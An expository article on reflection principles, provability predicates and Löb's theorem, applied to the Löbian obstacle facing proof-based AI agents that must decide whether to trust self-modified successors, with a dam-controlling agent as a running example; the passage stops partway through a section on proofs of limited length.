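# Reflection principles inside an agent's own axioms: assumed, derived and approximated

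## Provability predicates and the forms of a reflection principle

In mathematical logic, a reflection principle states that whatever a given formal theory proves is true. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy described it in roughly these words in 1968, and Halbach (2026) quotes their definition in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*. Alan Turing had already used such principles in 1939 to build sequences of theories, each stronger than the last.

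The principle is plausible, because people who use a theory to find things out presumably think its theorems are true, and it would be odd to accept the axioms while doubting what follows from them. Suppose a program takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, and is considering whether to build a second program that works the same way. It seems to need the premise that whatever is provably safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, however, a consistent theory of arithmetic can prove this premise about itself only for sentences that it already proves. Whether the agent's own theory can yield the principle, or someone has to add it as an axiom, depends a good deal on which version of the principle one means and on what one means by "yield".

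### Coding proofs as numbers

Here, a theory T is a set of axioms that a computer could list, together with the rules of logic. "T proves φ" means there is a finite list of formulas, ending in φ, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The usual example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe zero, the step from a number to the next one, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each formula that expresses a property, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

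These axioms are all about numbers, not formulas or proofs, so Kurt Gödel gave every formula a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* assigns 1 to the symbol "0" and 5 to the symbol "=", so the formula "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Raising the primes in turn to these powers and multiplying gives a single number, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number has only one prime factorisation, so factorising the number recovers the sequence. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′, the formal name of the number one. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so the same method can encode a whole proof as one enormous number. Logicians write ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ. Any coding will do, as long as a machine can both encode and decode.

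"The number p codes a proof of φ from the axioms of T" is a relation between two numbers, p and the code of φ. To check whether it holds, we decode p, confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and see whether the last line is φ. This check always ends. We can write it as a formula of arithmetic, Prf_T(p, x), such that T proves the formula for every pair of numbers that passes the check and proves its negation for every pair that fails.

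The provability predicate □_T⌜φ⌝ abbreviates "there is a number p such that Prf_T(p, ⌜φ⌝)". A search through 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a proof of φ if one exists, and will otherwise run forever. No algorithm can always tell in advance which will happen. T can therefore prove that φ is provable whenever it is, but often cannot prove that φ is unprovable when it isn't provable.

### Three conditions and a lemma

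Martin Löb identified three properties of the provability predicate, now known as the derivability conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, they replaced a more complicated list that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays drew up in 1939.

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □_T⌜φ⌝. The proof of φ has a code number, and T can verify by plain calculation that this number passes the check.
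- Distribution over implication: T proves □_T⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (□_T⌜φ⌝ → □_T⌜ψ⌝). Put a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ one after the other, add the line ψ, and the result is a proof of ψ; on the codes this is simple arithmetic.
- Provability of provability: T proves □_T⌜φ⌝ → □_T⌜□_T⌜φ⌝⌝. The reason given for necessitation is itself an argument about numbers, and a theory with enough induction can carry it out.

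Necessitation and provability of provability are easy to confuse. Necessitation is a fact about T, and it applies only once a proof of φ exists. Provability of provability is a conditional that T itself proves for every φ, including those that have no proof. The reflection principle is the step from □_T⌜φ⌝ back to φ, which nothing on the list provides.

The other tool is the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) that expresses a property of numbers, there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). In other words, D is equivalent to the claim that D's own code has property A. The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives in full, goes like this:

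1. Take the operation of putting a particular number in place of the variable x in a formula. On codes this is a computation, so arithmetic has a formula for it.
2. Let B(x) be the formula "the result of putting the number x into the formula with code x has a code with property A".
3. B(x) is a formula, so it has a code. Call it k.
4. Let D be the sentence B(k). Unpacked, D is the claim that the result of putting k into formula number k has a code with property A.
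5. But formula number k is B(x), and putting k into B(x) gives D. T can do this calculation, so T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

D contains the code of the shorter formula B(x), and its own code can be computed from that by arithmetic, so the construction is not circular. If A(x) is "x is not the code of a theorem of T", the lemma produces Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove it. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same lemma with a different A.

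### Consistency and soundness

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. For theories of arithmetic, this is the same as not proving 0 = 1. A theory is sound if it proves only sentences true of the ordinary natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false.

The converse fails, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, gave the standard counterexample, which adds the axiom "PA is not consistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove its own consistency, so the new theory is also consistent, even though its added axiom is false.

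A false claim about numbers can be consistent with PA because it can hold in a structure other than the ordinary numbers. By Gödel's completeness theorem, which Beklemishev (2006) states in a textbook draft, a first-order theory is consistent exactly when some structure satisfies all its axioms. So there is a structure M that satisfies every axiom of PA and has an element p satisfying the formula "p codes a proof of 0 = 1". This p cannot be an ordinary number, since PA proves of each ordinary number that it codes no such proof. M must therefore contain extra "numbers". Logicians call such a structure a nonstandard model.

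Nonstandard models also exist outside this example. *Integers can be infinite* gives a general argument for them. It extends PA with a new name c and the infinitely many axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction in the extended theory would be finite, so it would use only finitely many of these axioms. Some ordinary number would satisfy those axioms, and replacing c with it would give a proof of a contradiction in PA itself. So if PA is consistent, the extended theory is too, and in any model of it c names something other than an ordinary number.

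*Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)* (Pruss, 2025) describes the "proof" p in M. Inside M there is a list of the axioms that p uses. If an ordinary number coded that list, it would be a finite list of real axioms of PA. But for each finite list of its axioms, PA proves that the list is consistent, and M satisfies everything PA proves. So the code of the list is one of the extra numbers, and the list contains items that are not axioms of PA, or even formulas, because seen from outside M they are infinitely long. Pruss says that M and the ordinary numbers differ on whether PA is consistent partly because they differ on what PA is.

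A consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentences, which are sentences of the form "for every n, a mechanically checkable property holds of n". Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is a Π1 sentence, and so is the claim that PA is consistent, since it amounts to "for every p, p does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If such a theory proved a false Π1 sentence, some ordinary number would be a counterexample, and the theory could prove this by calculation. It would then prove both the general claim and an exception to it, which would make it inconsistent. Solovay's theory proves a false existential sentence, "there is a number that codes a proof of 0 = 1", which no finite amount of checking can refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls the stronger requirement that a theory prove no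 false sentence of this existential kind 1-consistency.

### Four strengths of reflection

An agent that reasons in a formal theory needs a formula to express that T is sound. *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle* (Łełyk, 2021) lists the four usual candidates from weakest to strongest.

| Name | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency statement, Con(T) | ¬□_T⌜0 = 1⌝ | T does not prove 0 = 1 |
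| Local reflection | □_T⌜φ⌝ → φ, for each sentence φ | If φ is provable in T, then φ |
| Uniform reflection | ∀x (□_T⌜φ(x)⌝ → φ(x)), for each formula φ(x) | For every number x, if φ(x) is provable in T, then φ(x) |
| Global reflection | ∀s (□_T(s) → True(s)), with s ranging over codes of sentences | Everything provable in T is true |

The consistency statement is one instance of local reflection. When φ is 0 = 1, the schema gives □_T⌜0 = 1⌝ → 0 = 1. Since T proves 0 ≠ 1, this instance is equivalent in T to ¬□_T⌜0 = 1⌝, which is Con(T). *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) also notes this, and adds that every instance of local reflection for PA is true in the standard natural numbers, although PA cannot prove them all. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives a sharper result, that even a very weak theory of arithmetic proves Con(T) equivalent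 to reflection for purely universal formulas. This makes the earlier point about Π1 sentences a theorem within arithmetic.

For other sentences, local reflection goes further than consistency. Suppose T is sound, and add Con(T) to it as an axiom. The enlarged theory cannot prove local reflection for the sentence "T is inconsistent", which is the implication "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent". If it could, it could use Con(T) to conclude that T does not prove its own inconsistency. That conclusion is equivalent to the consistency of T plus Con(T), so the enlarged theory would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

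Uniform reflection, which the papers on agents call the soundness schema, puts "for every x" inside the axiom, so that one sentence covers φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and the rest. Local reflection needs a separate sentence for each. For example, let φ(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 from PA". PA proves that φ(x) is provable for every x. Either x codes no such proof, and a calculation shows it, or x does code one, and then PA is inconsistent and proves everything. But PA does not prove "for every x, φ(x)", because that is Con(PA). PA with uniform reflection added does prove it. Halbach notes that, by a 1962 result of Solomon Feferman, uniform reflection is equivalent over PA to the schema "if φ(x) is provable for every x, then φ(x) holds for every x".

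The same gap underlies a recent dispute about the weakest item in the table. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that Con(PA) does not faithfully express the consistency of PA, which he identifies with a series of statements instead of one universal formula. In a nonstandard model, the formula's "for all x" also ranges over nonstandard numbers, so the formula does require more than that no standard number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Most of the literature keeps the usual formula, and "consistency statement" refers to that formula here.

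Global reflection comes closest to the English sentence, but Alfred Tarski showed that arithmetic has no formula for "true". If a formula True(x) worked for every sentence, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence D equivalent to "D is not true", a contradiction. Stating global reflection therefore requires a truth predicate, a new symbol with its own axioms, and how much global reflection implies depends heavily on those axioms. Halbach points out that with weak axioms it implies no more than local or uniform reflection does.

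Adding any of the four to a consistent theory can make it inconsistent. If T is sound, all instances of local and uniform reflection are true, so adding them is safe. Solovay's theory, though, proves that PA is inconsistent. Since it contains PA, it also proves its own inconsistency, so adding its own consistency statement produces a contradiction.

### Two other principles called reflection

Set theorists use "reflection" in a different sense. They picture the universe of sets as built up in levels, and by their reflection theorem, anything a single formula can express that holds in the whole universe already holds in some level. Ordinary set theory proves this separately for each formula. The theorem concerns the richness of the universe of sets and does not involve proofs. The two kinds of reflection are easier to confuse because Lévy worked on both.

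In the philosophy of probability, reflection is Bas van Fraassen's rule that a person's current credence (degree of belief) in a claim should match the credence she expects to have later. For example, someone who thinks tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave her 90% or 50% sure of rain should be 70% sure today. Like the logicians' principle, this rule is about trusting a reasoner, here one's later self, but it constrains credences and involves no provability predicate.

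### Added or derived

The easy way to get a reflection principle for T is to add its instances to T as axioms. The new theory proves more than T, but the added axioms are about proofs in T, not proofs in the new theory. An agent that reasons in the new theory therefore still lacks a reflection principle for its own current reasoning.

A claim that the principle is derived rather than assumed can mean quite different things. The most demanding is that T itself proves the principle. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ, in which case the conditional adds no new information.

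The principle for T may also be a theorem of a stronger theory. The usual case, which Halbach describes, extends PA with a truth predicate and axioms that fix how the truth of a compound sentence depends on the truth of its parts, and lets induction apply to formulas containing the new predicate. The resulting theory proves global reflection for PA. An agent that relies on this proof to trust PA is reasoning in the stronger theory, so it must already accept that theory, which cannot prove its own reflection principle.

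Finally, "derived" can mean that the principle follows from a criterion of good reasoning. The best-known version is the implicit commitment thesis, which holds that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to accepting that it is sound, even though soundness is not among the theory's logical consequences. The thesis gives a norm about what a reasoner ought to accept, which no formal derivation from axioms establishes. Halbach suspects that the commitment is a delusion. On his account, people tacitly assume a notion of truth or a structure that satisfies the axioms, use it to construct an informal soundness proof, and then forget the extra assumption. If he is right, the appeal to good reasoning is actually a proof in a stronger, unstated theory.

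## Why an agent wants to trust its own proofs, and why Löb's theorem forbids it

A person can accept arithmetic without deciding whether it is sound, but a program that acts only on proofs has to face that question as soon as it considers building another program of the same kind. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes how such a program would reason and where that reasoning fails. An agent "tiles" if it will approve building an agent very much like itself, with similar goals, which can then do the same.

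### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent knows the laws of its world. Let G be the statement that the outcome is acceptable, meaning that the agent reaches its goal or at least leaves the world in a harmless default state. Before taking an action b, the agent must prove in its theory T that "if I do b, then G". If it finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing, and the default state results.

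Suppose the agent runs the gates of a dam, and G is the statement that the water stays below the top of the wall. If the agent does nothing, the spillway stays open and the water stays low, which wastes some power but harms nobody. The agent may close a gate only after proving that G will hold if it closes the gate.

The program could write a new program to take over the dam. Rewriting its own code is a special case, in which the new version starts and the old one stops. Most rewrites change very little, so the new version will usually search for proofs in the same theory and follow the same rule as the old one. An agent that can't approve such a successor can't approve even minor changes to itself.

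Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer this as an idealisation, not as a design for a real agent, which would be uncertain about nearly everything and would rarely have a proof that an action works. The idealisation removes those difficulties, so the main thing left that can go wrong is the agent's trust in its own reasoning.

### The argument for building a successor

To build the successor, the parent must prove in T that doing so leads to G. The natural argument goes like this:

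1. The successor will either do nothing or perform some action b.
2. If it does nothing, the default state results, so G holds.
3. If it performs b, it has found a proof in T of the sentence "if the successor does b, then G". So that sentence is provable in T.
4. Since the sentence is provable in T, it is true. If the successor does b, then G.
5. The successor does b, so G holds.
6. G holds in both cases, so building the successor leads to G.

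The parent can get steps 1 and 3 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 restates the assumption about the default state, and steps 5 and 6 are elementary logic. Step 4 is the one that needs a reflection principle. If φ(b) is the sentence "if the successor does b, then G", the parent needs T to prove

∀b (□_T⌜φ(b)⌝ → φ(b)),

which is an instance of uniform reflection. It needs the "for every b" because it doesn't know which action the successor will choose. If there were only a few possible actions, the parent could manage with local reflection, using a separate instance for each, but Löb's theorem makes those just as hard to get.

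The parent needs the reflection in step 4 only for proofs it has not seen. If it had found and checked the successor's proof itself, it would have proved φ(b) and could act on that directly, without using the fact that φ(b) is provable. The parent's practice of acting on theorems of T that it has proved therefore does not justify step 4.

The parent can't avoid the problem by reading all the successor's proofs beforehand. The successor at the dam will decide what to do after seeing next month's rainfall, and there are too many possible rainfall records to go through. It may also run on a faster computer and find proofs that the parent would never reach. A parent that worked through every case would gain little by building the successor, because it would already have done all of the successor's thinking. Similarly, the programmers of a chess program can't list the moves it will make, but they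 can explain why it will tend to choose good ones. Step 4 is supposed to give the parent that kind of general confidence.

### The same step with utilities and probabilities

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, put the argument in a setting with expected utilities and uncertain observations, and the same step appears there. The difficulty is therefore not limited to goals that an agent either reaches or doesn't.

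Their agent makes an observation o and then chooses an action. It has three parts:

- A fallback policy, which assigns a default action to every observation. "Do nothing" is one possibility.
- A suggester, which is a program that looks for something better. It returns either an error or an action a together with a purported proof in T that a has at least as much expected utility, given o, as the fallback action.
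- A verifier, which checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

The suggester can be arbitrarily clever and untrustworthy, because nothing it proposes takes effect without a valid proof. The design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier proposal for a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it either takes the fallback action or takes an action that T proves is at least as good.

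Now suppose that one of the available actions replaces the agent's policy with a new one, built in the same way, with its own fallback, its own suggester and a verifier that checks proofs in a theory T′. To approve this action, the old agent has to prove that it is at least as good as the old fallback. Fallenstein and Soares get this from three statements:

- The value of making the change is the expected value of what the new policy will do, averaged over the observations it might make next. An extra term covers the possibility that the agent stops working as a separate unit that takes in observations and puts out actions.
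- Making the change and then following the new fallback would be at least as good as following the old fallback now.
- Whatever the next observation is, the new policy does at least as well as the new fallback.

The first two statements are about the environment, and the model assumes that T proves them. The third is the short argument again, but now T itself has to prove it about the new agent. From the new agent's code, T can prove that the agent's action will be either the fallback or one that T′ proves is at least as good. To get from "T′ proves it is at least as good" to "it is at least as good", T needs uniform reflection for T′.

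The agent would presumably like to keep using the same theory, so that T′ = T. The diagonal lemma lets us write a theory that extends standard set theory and contains the reflection schema for itself. But the schema's instance for 0 = 1 lets the theory prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem the theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so its verifier would accept any action from a suggester that could exploit the contradiction.

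If T and T′ are both ordinary set theory, which most mathematicians believe to be consistent, the schema isn't available, so the agent cannot use the argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle, after the theorem behind it. It blocks the general argument, but if a successor is simple enough to run on every possible input, the agent could still collect all the proofs and check them one at a time.

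Fallenstein and Soares concede that an agent which reasons about its environment by formal logic is unrealistic. They still think the case is worth studying, because logic handles source code well, unlike the physical world, and a self-improving system would probably use some kind of formal proof to be very confident of a property of its next version. They also expect similar problems without proofs, and cite a system that uses probabilities instead but is still subject to the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever because it trusts later versions of itself to do it.

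### Löb's theorem, line by line

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □_T⌜φ⌝ → φ, then T proves φ. T must satisfy the three derivability conditions and have the diagonal lemma, as Peano arithmetic and set theory do. The proof below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with a few steps spelled out. In it, □φ is short for □_T⌜φ⌝.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
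| 2 | D ↔ (□D → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □(D → (□D → φ)) | Necessitation, applied to half of line 2 |
| 4 | □D → □(□D → φ) | Distribution over implication, from line 3 |
| 5 | □(□D → φ) → (□□D → □φ) | Distribution over implication |
| 6 | □D → □□D | Provability of provability |
| 7 | □D → □φ | Logic, from lines 4, 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □D → φ | Logic, from lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | D | Logic, from lines 2 and 8 |
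| 10 | □D | Necessitation, applied to line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Logic, from lines 8 and 10 |

D is a sentence equivalent to "if D is provable, then φ". Lines 2 to 7 don't use the assumption, so they hold for any φ. They show that a proof of D could always be turned into a proof of φ. Line 8 uses the assumption to get from "φ is provable" to φ. Line 8 is equivalent to D, so T has proved D, and a proof of D yields φ.

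Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and in 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem began as the answer to this question. T proves the sentence, even though it looks consistent either way. If T proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, and the theorem gives H. Taking φ to be 0 = 1 also gives Gödel's second theorem. If T proves that 0 = 1 is unprovable, then it proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and therefore 0 = 1.

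T can't prove □φ → φ even when T is sound and every such sentence is true. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, traces this to nonstandard models, in which the only "proof" of φ may be coded by a nonstandard number. Such a proof doesn't guarantee that φ holds, and T's axioms can't rule it out.

The version the agent needs, with "for every b" in front, has the same problem. Suppose T proves ∀b (□φ(b) → φ(b)), and let ψ be the sentence ∀b φ(b). Any proof of ψ yields a proof of each φ(b), so T proves that □ψ implies □φ(b) for every b, and therefore that □ψ implies φ(b) for every b. This is □ψ → ψ, so T proves ψ by Löb's theorem.

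In the dam example, ψ is the statement that, for every b, G will hold if the successor does b. So the program can prove step 4 only if it can already prove that every possible setting of the gates is safe, in which case the successor doesn't need to check anything. In the setting with utilities, T would have to prove that every action is at least as good as the new fallback. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this would make the new fallback the worst of all possible policies.

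### A shorter proof of a different result

A quicker argument shows only that T can't contain the whole schema of local reflection for itself. It uses Gödel's sentence γ, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. This version is from Halbach.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ ↔ ¬□γ | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □γ → ¬γ | Logic, from line 1 |
| 3 | □γ → γ | Local reflection for γ |
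| 4 | ¬□γ | Logic, from lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | γ | Logic, from lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | □γ | Necessitation, applied to line 5 |

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so T is inconsistent. The proof uses only one of the three derivability conditions, necessitation. T doesn't need induction either; Robinson arithmetic (Q), a weak theory containing a few basic facts about addition and multiplication, is enough.

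The argument doesn't depend on □ meaning "provable", either. It works for any predicate of sentences that satisfies reflection and necessitation, such as "the agent knows that". Logicians usually credit the result to Richard Montague, who published a theorem of this kind in 1963, although his assumptions were not quite the same. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, proves a version for artificial agents that store what they know as sentences. It assumes four things about the agent's knowledge:

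- Whatever the agent knows is true.
- The agent knows every instance of that principle.
- The agent knows every theorem of Q.
- If the agent knows φ → ψ and knows φ, it knows ψ.

This list has no general rule of necessitation. Instead, the last three items let the agent carry out lines 1 to 5 inside its own knowledge. Bolander's proof therefore goes through much the same reasoning twice, once about what is the case and once about what the agent knows. He notes that Montague had assumed slightly less, namely that the agent knows the axioms of logic and of Q.

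Even an agent running a dam could meet a sentence that causes the same kind of trouble as γ, because such sentences can come from ordinary information. Bolander gives the example of a robot that stacks blocks and knows nothing about any striped block. Its programmers want it to know this, so they give it the sentence "nothing that I know is about a striped block". But this sentence is itself about a striped block. If the robot knows it, then it is true, and if it is true, the robot doesn't know it. Bolander can fix this by defining "about" more carefully. The sentences that come from the diagonal lemma are harder to get rid of, because they need nothing beyond arithmetic.

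Dropping the requirement that the agent's beliefs be true doesn't avoid inconsistency either. In 1980, Richmond Thomason proved a companion theorem about an agent that believes its beliefs are true, though some may be false. In Bolander's version, the agent also believes the theorems of Q and draws the obvious conclusions from what it believes. If the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation and, whenever it believes something, also believes that it believes it, then the theory that describes the agent is inconsistent.

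Löb's theorem and the simple form of Montague's theorem both rule out the full reflection schema, but they differ in what they assume and in how much they rule out.

| | Löb's theorem | Simple form of Montague's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the predicate | Necessitation, distribution over implication, provability of provability | Necessitation |
| Reflection assumed | One instance, for any φ you like | One instance, for γ |
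| Conclusion | T proves φ | T is inconsistent |

Löb's theorem applies to each instance of reflection separately, including the ones the agent needs. The agent therefore can't avoid it by giving up reflection for peculiar sentences such as γ and keeping it for sentences about dams. That restriction would be enough if Montague's result were the only obstacle. The proof of Löb's theorem wouldn't apply to a predicate that doesn't distribute over implication, but Montague's argument still would.

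### Two repairs that fail

The parent can get as far as step 3 by itself, proving that whatever the successor does will be provably acceptable. The only thing missing is the inference from "provably acceptable" to "acceptable". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider two changes to the rule for acting that are meant to let the agent do without this inference, and they reject both.

One is to make the rule refer to itself. The agent may act if it proves that the action either leads to G or hands control to an agent that satisfies this same rule. The parent then only has to show that its successor follows the rule, which it can read off from the code. There is nothing illegitimate about a rule that mentions itself, since the diagonal lemma provides one. If we leave out the details about particular actions, it comes down to a sentence S such that T proves

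S ↔ □(G ∨ S).

Unfortunately, T also proves S. The formula S → (G ∨ S) is a tautology, so by necessitation and distribution T proves □S → □(G ∨ S). Since □(G ∨ S) is equivalent to S, T proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.

The argument doesn't depend on what G is. If G were replaced by 0 = 1, S would be Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, and it would still be a theorem. The rule permits every action, including one that floods the valley. It fails because each agent in the chain can satisfy it by pointing to the next one, so no agent ever has to bring about G. A cleverer choice of S wouldn't help, because any two sentences that satisfy this equivalence are provably equivalent by the fixed point theorem of provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

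The other change is to let the agent act on weaker conclusions. Suppose the parent can prove that if it builds the successor, G will be provable. The agent is now allowed to act on this. A grandparent considering such a parent can then prove only that G will be provably provable, so the agent is allowed to act on that too, and on any number of repetitions of "provably". If T is sound, each of these conclusions implies G, so the agent can safely rely on them.

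The difficulty appears when the agent thinks about a successor that follows this more generous rule. Write □ⁿG for G with n boxes in front. The successor will have proved □ⁿG for some n, but the parent hasn't seen the proof and doesn't know what n will be. All it can conclude is that there is some n for which □ⁿG holds, whereas the rule requires a definite number. Could T supply one? Suppose it proved, for some particular m,

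(for some n, □ⁿG) → □ᵐG.

If □ᵐ⁺¹G holds, then the left-hand side holds with n = m + 1, so T would prove □(□ᵐG) → □ᵐG. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □ᵐG, and if T is sound, G would be true whether or not the agent built anything. A definite number is therefore available only when the agent doesn't need a successor.

We could extend the rule again, so that "for some n, □ⁿG" also counts as good enough. But then a successor might act on a proof of that, or on a proof that it is provable, and the parent would face the same problem one level up. Ending this regress would require a single sentence S, meaning "this is good enough", such that a proof of S is itself good enough. T would then prove □S → S, and by Löb's theorem T would prove S whatever G was, just as with the rule that refers to itself.

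### Four requirements for a solution

Getting an agent to approve some successor is not hard. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want more than that, and their paper lists four things a satisfactory solution should provide.

An agent should be able to trust its successors through any number of rewrites. A parent can take step 4 if it reasons in a stronger theory than its successor does, but then every generation is weaker than the one before it, and a finite stack of theories allows only a finite number of rewrites. An agent that expects to keep improving itself can't work within a fixed limit, particularly if every minor correction to its code counts toward that limit.

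An agent that knows it can prove every case of a general statement should also be able to accept the statement itself. An agent reasoning in Peano arithmetic can't always do this, because Peano arithmetic proves that every case of its own consistency statement is provable but doesn't prove the statement itself. An agent that has to keep a dam safe indefinitely could similarly know that, for each day, it can prove the water will stay low that day, yet be unable to conclude that the water will always stay low.

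An agent should be able to approve its own code. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving one's code unchanged as a choice that needs the same kind of justification as a rewrite. An agent that can approve only weaker successors cannot justify that choice. It would have to refuse to switch on an exact copy of itself, even though it relies on the same code to make that decision.

Finally, the agent should trust an outside prover as much as it trusts itself. Suppose a machine next to the dam searches for proofs in T and prints the theorems it finds. The agent has read the machine's code and knows that it works correctly. The machine prints "if you close gate 3, then G". If the agent had found the proof itself, it would close the gate. But it knows only that the sentence is provable, so without reflection it can't act until it has found or checked a proof for itself. It would then treat two identical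 computations differently because of where they took place. This requirement also rules out solutions that make an exception only for successors, because the machine is not a successor.

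## What a theory can prove about its own soundness without new axioms

Löb's theorem prevents a theory such as PA from proving in general that its theorems are true, but PA does prove reflection for any single proof, for any finite part of its axioms and for all proofs up to a fixed length. A program that acts on proofs could use each of these results, but none of them justifies the step the parent at the dam needed, from "the successor will have found a proof" to "what it proved is true".

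### One proof at a time

For any particular number n and any sentence φ, T proves

Prf_T(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ,

or "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". There are two cases.

- Suppose n does code a proof of φ. Then T proves φ, by that very proof, and the conditional follows from φ.
- Suppose it doesn't. Then T proves by calculation that n codes no such proof, and a conditional with a false first half holds automatically.

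Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with noticing that T proves all of these conditionals. Even a weak theory of arithmetic can carry out the argument above, so it proves that T proves every one of them.

Joining the cases gives "for every x, if x codes a proof of φ, then φ". Since x doesn't occur in φ, this is equivalent to "if some x codes a proof of φ, then φ". This is local reflection, which T proves only when it already proves φ.

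The two-case argument fails here because it would have to work for an unspecified x. With a particular n, we derived φ in the first case by using the proof coded by n. If we only suppose that some x codes a proof of φ, we have no proof to use. All we can derive in T is that φ is provable, which we had already supposed.

So an agent can rely on any proof it has in front of it. Suppose the machine next to the dam prints its entire proof, not just the theorem. The agent can turn the printout into a number n, calculate that n passes the check, and conclude that closing gate 3 is safe. This takes about as much work as reading the proof. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a harder case, in which there is a short proof that a proof exists, but the proof itself is astronomically long, so the machine can't check it.

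### Finitely many axioms

An agent can trust proofs that it hasn't seen if they use only a fixed, finite part of its axioms. Let W be any finite list of axioms of PA. Then for every formula φ(x), PA proves

∀x (□_W⌜φ(x)⌝ → φ(x)).

This is uniform reflection for W, and it covers every proof from W, including those no one ever finds. Gadsby notes that the same is true of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

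The obvious argument for soundness is that the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths, so every line of a proof is true. To give this argument in PA, we need a formula that means "true". Tarski showed that no formula works for all sentences, but for each n there is a formula Tr_n that works for sentences of complexity up to n. Complexity is roughly the number of times "for every" and "there is" alternate at the front of the sentence. At the bottom level, a calculation settles whether a sentence is true. One level up, a sentence of the form "there is an x such that…" is true if replacing x with some number gives a true sentence of the level below. Higher levels work the same way, but each adds another quantifier to the truth formula, so no single formula covers every level.

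These partial truth predicates are useful because, for every sentence φ of complexity up to n, PA proves Tr_n(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ (Artemov 2024, *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "Tr_n does not hold of D", but D has complexity greater than n, so this property does not apply to D and there is no contradiction.

PA can now prove reflection for W:

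1. W is finite, so some n is at least as large as the complexity of all its axioms and of φ(x).
2. A proof from W might take a detour through more complex formulas. By a theorem of Gerhard Gentzen, which PA can prove, we can rewrite any such proof so that no line has complexity above n.
3. Each axiom of W satisfies Tr_n, and the rules of logic preserve Tr_n.
4. By induction on the number of lines, every line satisfies Tr_n.
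5. The last line is φ(x), so φ(x) holds.

Step 4 uses an induction axiom for a formula that contains Tr_n. W can't both supply this axiom and carry out the rest of the argument, or it would prove its own soundness. If we make W larger, n may go up, and PA then has to use induction for a more complex formula.

Set theory offers a different route, through another principle also called reflection. For any finite list of axioms of ZFC and any formula, some level of the universe of sets satisfies those axioms and gives the formula the same truth value as it has in the whole universe. If the formula follows from the axioms, it holds in that level, and therefore in the universe.

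Every proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, and PA proves this. If PA also proved "for every k, the first k axioms are sound", it would have reflection for itself. PA does prove the claim for each particular k, but each proof is different, and the proofs need more and more induction as k grows.

This helps the agent. A parent that reasons in PA can build a successor that accepts only proofs from W. The parent's argument then works, because "provable from W" implies "true" for every action b the successor might choose. The parent doesn't have to know which proofs the successor will find. W could be large enough to prove nearly everything a program needs to prove about dams.

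But the successor reasons in W, so it can only approve an agent with axioms weaker than W. The parent can choose W with a thousand generations in mind, but whichever W it chooses, each later generation must have weaker axioms than the one before.

### Proofs of limited length

We could limit the length of proofs instead of the axioms. Let Con_T(n) be the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 from T has n symbols or fewer. If T is consistent, it proves Con_T(n) for each particular n, because a calculation can check the finitely many strings of at most n symbols.

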